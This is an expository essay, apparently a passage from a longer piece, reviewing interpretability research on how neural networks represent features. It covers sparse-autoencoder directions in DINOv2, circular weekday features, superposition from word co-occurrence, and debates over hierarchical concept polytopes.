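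Many of the directions had a recognisable meaning. Those that mattered most for outlining objects responded to borders, and others responded to shadows or converging lines, which help in judging depth. One type was active everywhere except on an object such as a rabbit, but this activity disappeared when the researchers hid the rabbit. They interpret this type as meaning "the object is present, but not here", though the conference version of *Into the Rabbit Hull* says it may simply be evidence about the object spread over other parts of the image.

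So eight directions per token explain most of the activation, which supports describing it as a sparse sum of directions. But the paper's definition of the linear representation hypothesis (LRH) also requires the directions to be nearly perpendicular, and the SAE's directions departed from this in several ways.

Fel and colleagues computed an almost evenly spread arrangement of 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions to see how far apart they could be. No two had a cosine similarity above about 0.066 in absolute value. The SAE's directions included many pairs that were far more closely aligned, and more such pairs than a random arrangement has. They were also concentrated in relatively few dimensions. The 100 directions most useful for a given task, such as judging depth, were more similar to one another than 100 chosen at random.

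Some pairs of SAE entries, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. This is compatible with features being directions, because the SAE can't use negative strengths and so needs two entries for a single line with white at one end and black at the other. Three other directions, for the left, right and bottom of the image, were active across the whole dataset. They count against the idea that every feature is sparse, but position could still be a direction.

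The alignment between directions could also come partly from the type of SAE used. Fel and colleagues required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, because ordinary SAEs give inconsistent results from one training run to the next. Averages of activations keep whatever those activations have in common. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the same large first coordinate, so their cosine similarity is 0.8 even though their second coordinates are opposite. The opposite pairs show that not all activations share one large component, but the constraint could still have made many directions more similar. Fel and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the SAE puts more of its directions in the dimensions where activations vary more.

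These findings challenge the strictest version of the LRH. A model can represent features as directions without spacing them evenly, and it may even benefit from giving related features similar directions, as Vompa noted of "Christmas" and "December". In DINOv2, though, directions that were often active together were only slightly more aligned than others (correlation 0.28). Fel and colleagues note that the way the SAE works may automatically produce a positive correlation.

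### Paths between tokens

*Into the Rabbit Hull* then reports three tests of the MRH, all on images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Fel and colleagues call the results "compatible evidence, not proof", since other structures could produce the same patterns. The tests examine where activations lie, and none changes an activation to see how the model responds.

In the first test, Fel and colleagues followed a straight line from one token's activation to another's and measured how far points along it were from the nearest real activation. The line soon moved away from the data. They then connected each activation to its nearest neighbours and took the shortest path along these connections. This path stayed close to the data throughout. They argue that this fits a sum of polytopes, in which a path can move along one face after another.

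But a Minkowski sum of convex polytopes is itself convex, so if the activations filled one, as the hypothesis originally required, we would not expect a straight line between two of them to leave it. The looser version avoids this problem because it doesn't require the whole set to be convex. Alternatively, the line may stay inside the shape but pass through a part with few activations.

The other half of the result was almost guaranteed, because a path that goes from one real activation to the next can't get far from real activations, whatever shape they form.

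Sparse directions would give the same result. Suppose each token has either feature A, along the first axis, or feature B, along the second, at any strength from 0 to 2. The straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 2) passes through (1, 1), which is a distance of 1 from the nearest possible activation. The path along the first axis to the origin and then along the second passes only through possible activations.

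### Blocks of archetypes

If the MRH is right, a table of which archetypes occur together should fall into blocks, one per tile. When Fel and colleagues reordered such a table by clustering, bright blocks appeared along the diagonal.

Correlated directions would also produce some blocks. Features for rabbit ears, rabbit fur and grass, for example, tend to appear in the same pictures, and clustering places such features next to each other in the table.

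By contrast, the SAE's table of which directions occurred together in DINOv2 showed no clear groups. Fel and colleagues compared that table with random and shuffled versions, which helps to separate real structure from chance. The blocks in the archetype table need the same comparison before they can be strong evidence. They also need a check that archetypes from the same block trade off against each other, as members of a tile should.

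### Ten archetypes per image

*Into the Rabbit Hull* compares the SAE with archetypal analysis, a 1990s method that describes every data point as a weighted average of a few archetypes, which must themselves be weighted averages of data points. This is the simplest case of the MRH, with a single tile. Although archetypal analysis is more constrained than the SAE, it reconstructed the activations at least as accurately with only ten archetypes per image as the SAE did with its 32,000 directions.

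However, "10 archetypes per image" suggests that the archetypes are fitted separately to each image, while the SAE uses the same directions for all images. Ten archetypes with 768 coordinates each amount to 7,680 numbers fitted to one image's 261 tokens. In the SAE, only the selection and strength of existing directions can change from image to image. A fairer comparison would use a dictionary of ten directions fitted to the same image.

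We can partly predict the result of such a comparison. Ten archetypes lie in a flat subspace of at most nine dimensions, just as three points lie in a plane, and so does every weighted average of them. PCA, applied to a single image, finds the nine-dimensional flat subspace with the smallest squared error. Nine principal components plus the image's average activation therefore give a squared error no larger than ten archetypes do.

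So the low error mainly shows that activations within one image vary in few dimensions. Fel and colleagues also found this in a separate PCA, even after removing information about each token's position. We would expect the same low dimensionality if features were directions and each image contained only a few of them, such as "rabbit", "grass" and "shadow" at varying strengths.

The gap between the two errors would be more informative. If the error with ten archetypes were almost as low as with nine principal components, the activations would have to lie almost entirely inside a shape with ten corners, which a round cloud in nine dimensions would not. That would be evidence for a convex region with landmarks at its corners, at least within one image. Testing the full MRH would require a single dictionary of archetypes for all images, with several tiles, and a comparison with an SAE that uses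 the same number of vectors and coefficients per token.

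## Do circles and polytopes count against directions?

Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The days repeat, so placing them in order along one direction would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. The circle counts against the claim that every feature has one direction, but it doesn't support convex regions, because a circle, unlike a disc, isn't convex.

### When two dimensions make one feature

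Plotting any two features against each other gives a two-dimensional picture, so we need a way to tell a true two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. They treat latitude and longitude as an example of the first kind. Dog breeds that each have their own axis would be an example of the second. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

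A full circle is irreducible. Its coordinates aren't independent, because a point whose first coordinate is 1 must have 0 as its second, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. We also can't split off a one-dimensional part, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points.

The days of the week, as seven separate points on a circle, are a less clear case. A line through two of the points misses the other five, so the days are reducible under the strict definition. Engels and colleagues therefore use two graded scores: the lowest mutual information between the two parts across all rotations, and the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the scores were 0.95 bits and 47.5%. By these scores, the days are less reducible than a typical group of SAE directions, but the researchers concede that the degree of reducibility may be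 subjective.

Engels and colleagues found the circles with SAEs, even though an SAE's dictionary contains only single directions. To rebuild a circle from two entries, an SAE would have to use both for most points, which training penalizes. It tends instead to learn many entries around the circle, each close to its neighbours. The researchers therefore grouped entries by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century, all ranked in the top 28 for irreducibility. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. Few of the other groups were interpretable, and the researchers don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

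The circles were usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, and the circle widened as intensity increased, so Engels and colleagues describe the whole shape as a cone. A stronger "Monday" is then a longer vector pointing the same way, which is what Olah calls "intensity as scaling".

### Calendar arithmetic

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, although it has the circles too.

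The researchers then fitted a linear map from the day's activation to a position on a circle. They moved the activation from, say, Monday's position to Thursday's, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

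At layer 8 of Mistral, the circle from the SAE worked nearly as well as a plane fitted to the task, although the researchers had found the circle without labels. They subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's, so a negative number means that the intervention worked. The average was −2.01 for the plane of the SAE's circle and −2.58 for the fitted plane. The SAE's plane was also less specific to one layer. At layer 6, the average was −2.32 for the same SAE plane and 0.03 for the same fitted plane.

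At layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points across the plane, from the centre to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the model's top answer. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. If so, the points that the model treats as Monday form a convex wedge that extends past the circle, rather than a bounded region.

Seven directions would give the same wedges. If we draw seven arrows of length one from the centre to the days and assign each point to the arrow with which it has the largest dot product, the plane splits into seven wedges, and a point moving straight out from the centre stays in its wedge. The pentagon of five features in the toy models is the same kind of arrangement.

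By contrast, the result doesn't fit a tile whose archetypes are the seven days. Neighboring days are about 51 degrees apart on the circle, so the point halfway between Monday and Wednesday lies at Tuesday's angle, 0.62 of the radius from the center. In a tile, this point would be half Monday and half Wednesday, but the model treats it as Tuesday if only the angle matters. But the experiment covers only one layer of one model, and the top answer alone doesn't show how strongly the model represents each day.

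The days also form separate clusters on the circle, with nothing between them in ordinary text. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" land between Monday and Tuesday at layer 30 of Mistral. This suggests the circle represents continuous time, but they didn't intervene on these in-between positions.

Gärdenfors' theory allows for a circular feature, since hue is already a circular quality dimension in it. "Weekend" could be the arc from Saturday to Sunday, which is convex if we measure "between" around the circle. The arc isn't convex in activation space, because the straight segment between the two days leaves it. The circle therefore fits his idea of a space organised by similarity better than the idea of convex regions of activations.

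### From lines to subspaces

The first version of the paper had the broader title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024). It set off a discussion among interpretability researchers about whether a circle is really nonlinear. In response, Engels and colleagues separated two claims within the LRH: that each feature lies along a line, and that an activation is a sparse sum of features. They dispute only the first, and replace the usual formula with

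activation = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₙfₙ

Here each f is a short list of numbers, and each V is a matrix that maps the list into its own subspace of the activations. For a weekday, f could be (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the day's angle on the circle. If every f contains just one number, the formula reduces to the original LRH formula.

On this broader reading, a feature can be a linear subspace of any small dimension, so the circle is not a counterexample. Linear probes can read cos θ and sin θ separately, and the feature's vector still adds to those of other features.

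Multi-dimensional features take up more room than one-dimensional ones. The 2024 version of Engels and colleagues' paper proves that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces a model can fit is at least exponential in its width, but that the exponent in this lower bound is inversely proportional to the square of the subspaces' dimension. The exponent for two-dimensional features is therefore a quarter of the exponent for one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues infer that models will use extra dimensions only for features that need them. The calculation assumes that all features have the maximum dimension, so the real loss of capacity is probably much smaller.

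The broader reading also makes the LRH harder to distinguish from the region account, because the formula doesn't restrict the shape that f traces out. If f always lies in a triangle, for example, that triangle is a tile with three archetypes, so finding the subspace doesn't show which account is right.

### Curved features and the onion code

Other features follow curves rather than circles. Prieto and colleagues cite work in which language models represent integers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) cites *When models manipulate manifolds* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of the geometry of a counting task. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface. Release dates in Llama 2-7B also follow a curve.

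A curve such as a circle can fit inside a low-dimensional subspace, so it is compatible with the broader linear representation hypothesis (LRH). But a bent curve isn't convex, and its convex hull includes many points that the model may never use.

The onion code is a more serious exception to linearity. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found it in 2024 in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. When trained to repeat a sequence, the networks stored the item at each position at a different order of magnitude, like the layers of an onion, so no fixed subspace held the item at a given position. These networks aren't transformers, in which normalisation makes magnitude an unreliable way to store information.

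### Circles from words that occur together

In March 2026, Prieto and colleagues offered an explanation of circles that needs only one-dimensional features. In the original toy models, the features were mostly uncorrelated, so every false reading was noise. Real words are correlated, so a false reading can help, as in Vompa's example of "Christmas" and "December".

The researchers tested this with a setup called Bag-of-Words Superposition. Each sample is a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia, represented as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that shows which common words occur in it. An autoencoder compresses the list into fewer dimensions, such as 1,000, and rebuilds it through a ReLU. Each word is a feature, so the researchers know exactly what the features are, unlike in a language model.

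The months formed a circle in the autoencoder's weights. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and a principal component analysis of the month data alone gives the same circle. The researchers then trained a decoder without a ReLU, which recovered the months, explaining 98% of their variance.

This second result shows that the month vectors must extend well beyond the plane of the plot, because a linear decoder can't recover twelve separately varying values from two numbers. Each month still has its own direction, and the circle appears in the plane where the vectors differ most.

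"Christmas" has a similar direction to "December", so December helps the autoencoder reconstruct it. If all twelve months occur together, their contributions nearly cancel, like twelve equal arrows pointing to the hours on a clock face, so they don't produce a false reading for "Christmas".

Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, can also favour this arrangement. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a vector of about length one for every word, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. The best linear solution in 1,000 dimensions, which uses the correlations, has a total of only 1,000. In a smaller test with twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and in perpendicular directions when it had twelve.

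The autoencoder isn't a transformer and ignores word order. But the explanation fits GPT-2, which has circles for days and months but can't do calendar arithmetic. Nava and Wyart describe a similar result from *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), in which continuous properties of words, such as the season of a month, produce circles through word co-occurrence.

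But correlations can't explain every circle. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic also form circles, as the transformer trained on division did, even though every pair of numbers occurs together equally often in the data. Prieto and colleagues call such features "value-coding" because the network needs a numerical value, such as a sine, cosine or coordinate, whereas a "presence-coding" feature only indicates whether something is present.

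One example is a network trained to output the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so there were no correlations to exploit. Linear probes still explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities held out from the probes' training. Keeping only those coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing only those coordinates reduced it to 22.4%. For modular addition, the corresponding figures were 100%, 94.0% and 3.1%.

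Both explanations of Mistral's weekday circle could be true. Co-occurrence may arrange the days in a circle, which the model then uses for arithmetic if it becomes capable enough. Either way, a linear probe can read the quantities that make up the circle. The circle shows that some features need two directions together, but we don't need to treat every circular plot as a new kind of feature, because correlations can explain such plots.

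### Categories with corners

Some shapes found in language models are convex. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. derive polytopes from directions. Their earlier method needed pairs of opposites such as "king" and "queen", but "animal" has no natural opposite, so they represent "animal" as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction.

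Adding a multiple of the "animal" vector to an activation at the last layer should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "penguin". Each word's score changes in proportion to its dot product with the added vector, so all animal words must have the same dot product with it. All other words must share a second value. We can set this second value to zero, because shifting every word's vector by the same amount doesn't affect the softmax.

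In two dimensions, and in the coordinates of the causal inner product, we could have:

| Word | Position | Score for animal (1, 0) | Score for mammal (1, 1) | Score for bird (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| penguin | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| rose | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The polytope for a category is the convex hull of the vectors for its members. Here, the hull of "mammal" and "bird" is the segment from (1, 1) to (1, −1). Adding "reptile" and "fish" would make it a tetrahedron, provided the model can give the four classes any combination of probabilities. A tetrahedron is a simplex, the simplest polytope with a given number of corners.

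The hierarchy appears as a right angle, since going from "animal" to "mammal" adds (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Steering along (0, 1) changes the odds of "dog" against "penguin", but steering along (1, 0) doesn't. In the full theory, each level of a hierarchy adds another simplex in a perpendicular subspace. This resembles the sum of tiles in the MRH.

But the corners of these polytopes are vectors for features, and the theory doesn't confine activations to the space between them. Adding the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" gives (2, 0), which is outside the segment and would be invalid if the segment were a bounded region. It still has a sensible effect, raising the scores of "dog" and "penguin" equally without changing the score of "rose". The theory also gives every animal word the same score, whereas in Gärdenfors' theory some members are more typical than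 others. The polytope is therefore a convex summary of several directions, and it is the directions that change the model's output.

Park et al. tested the theory on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They estimated each concept's vector from some of its words and checked it on others. According to the blog post *Paper Review* (2025), words left out of the estimate in Gemma scored close to the predicted value if they belonged to the concept and close to zero if they didn't. This pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the word vectors. The cosine similarities between concept vectors also reflected the concepts' distances in WordNet.

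### Do random words form simplices too?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which found that made-up categories were as perpendicular as real ones, makes the same objection to the polytopes. The critics put about a hundred unrelated words into each of five nonsense categories and ran Park et al.'s code unchanged. These categories formed simplices, and so did the real animal categories when the critics replaced Gemma's word vectors with random, untrained ones.

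Four points form a tetrahedron unless they all lie in one plane, which almost never happens by chance in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. We should therefore expect any set of categories to form a simplex.

The right angles between general and specific concepts could also follow from the method. The critics show this with six letters, a to f, whose vectors are all perpendicular. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and call a alone a "lant". If a concept's vector is the average of its members,

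blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)
lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
lant − blegg = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of the first and last lines is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The hierarchy is invented, but it passes the test because the lant is also one of the bleggs used to compute the average.

Park replied to this point online with a new test that split the data so that general and specific concepts no longer shared words. In our example, we would estimate "blegg" from b and c only, which gives (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0). The difference becomes (1, −1/2, −1/2, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with "blegg" is −1/2, so the right angle disappears. Park reports that the right angles also disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for Gemma's real ones. This is good evidence that words for mammals share a component with words for other animals. The angles between general and specific concepts therefore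 regain some value as evidence, though those between unrelated concepts do not.

Park's reply is weaker on the simplices, whose existence isn't evidence of anything the model learned. He says the contribution was to define vectors with a length, from which polytopes follow, and that in theory the words of each category should cluster at its corner. That clustering would be a real test if the words hadn't been used to locate the corners.

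Nava and Wyart accept that the hierarchy is real but question what it is for. They found that words close together in WordNet occur together more often, and that in one fitted curve this association falls by about 70% with each extra step. They used only such a curve to predict that the main directions among word vectors would first separate animals from plants, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. Both word2vec, an older word-vector method, and Gemma 2B showed this pattern. Vectors built from the curve also had nearly right angles between general and specific concepts, while pairing concepts with the wrong parents gave very different angles. The geometry could therefore come from word statistics, even if the model doesn't need it to control "mammal" and "animal" separately.

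The results above all concern the vectors for single tokens at the last layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies the middle layers and includes names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". According to Nava and Wyart's summary, a linear map can predict the representation of a general concept from that of a more specific one. This is compatible with features being either directions or convex regions, as are the linear maps between different Othello models.
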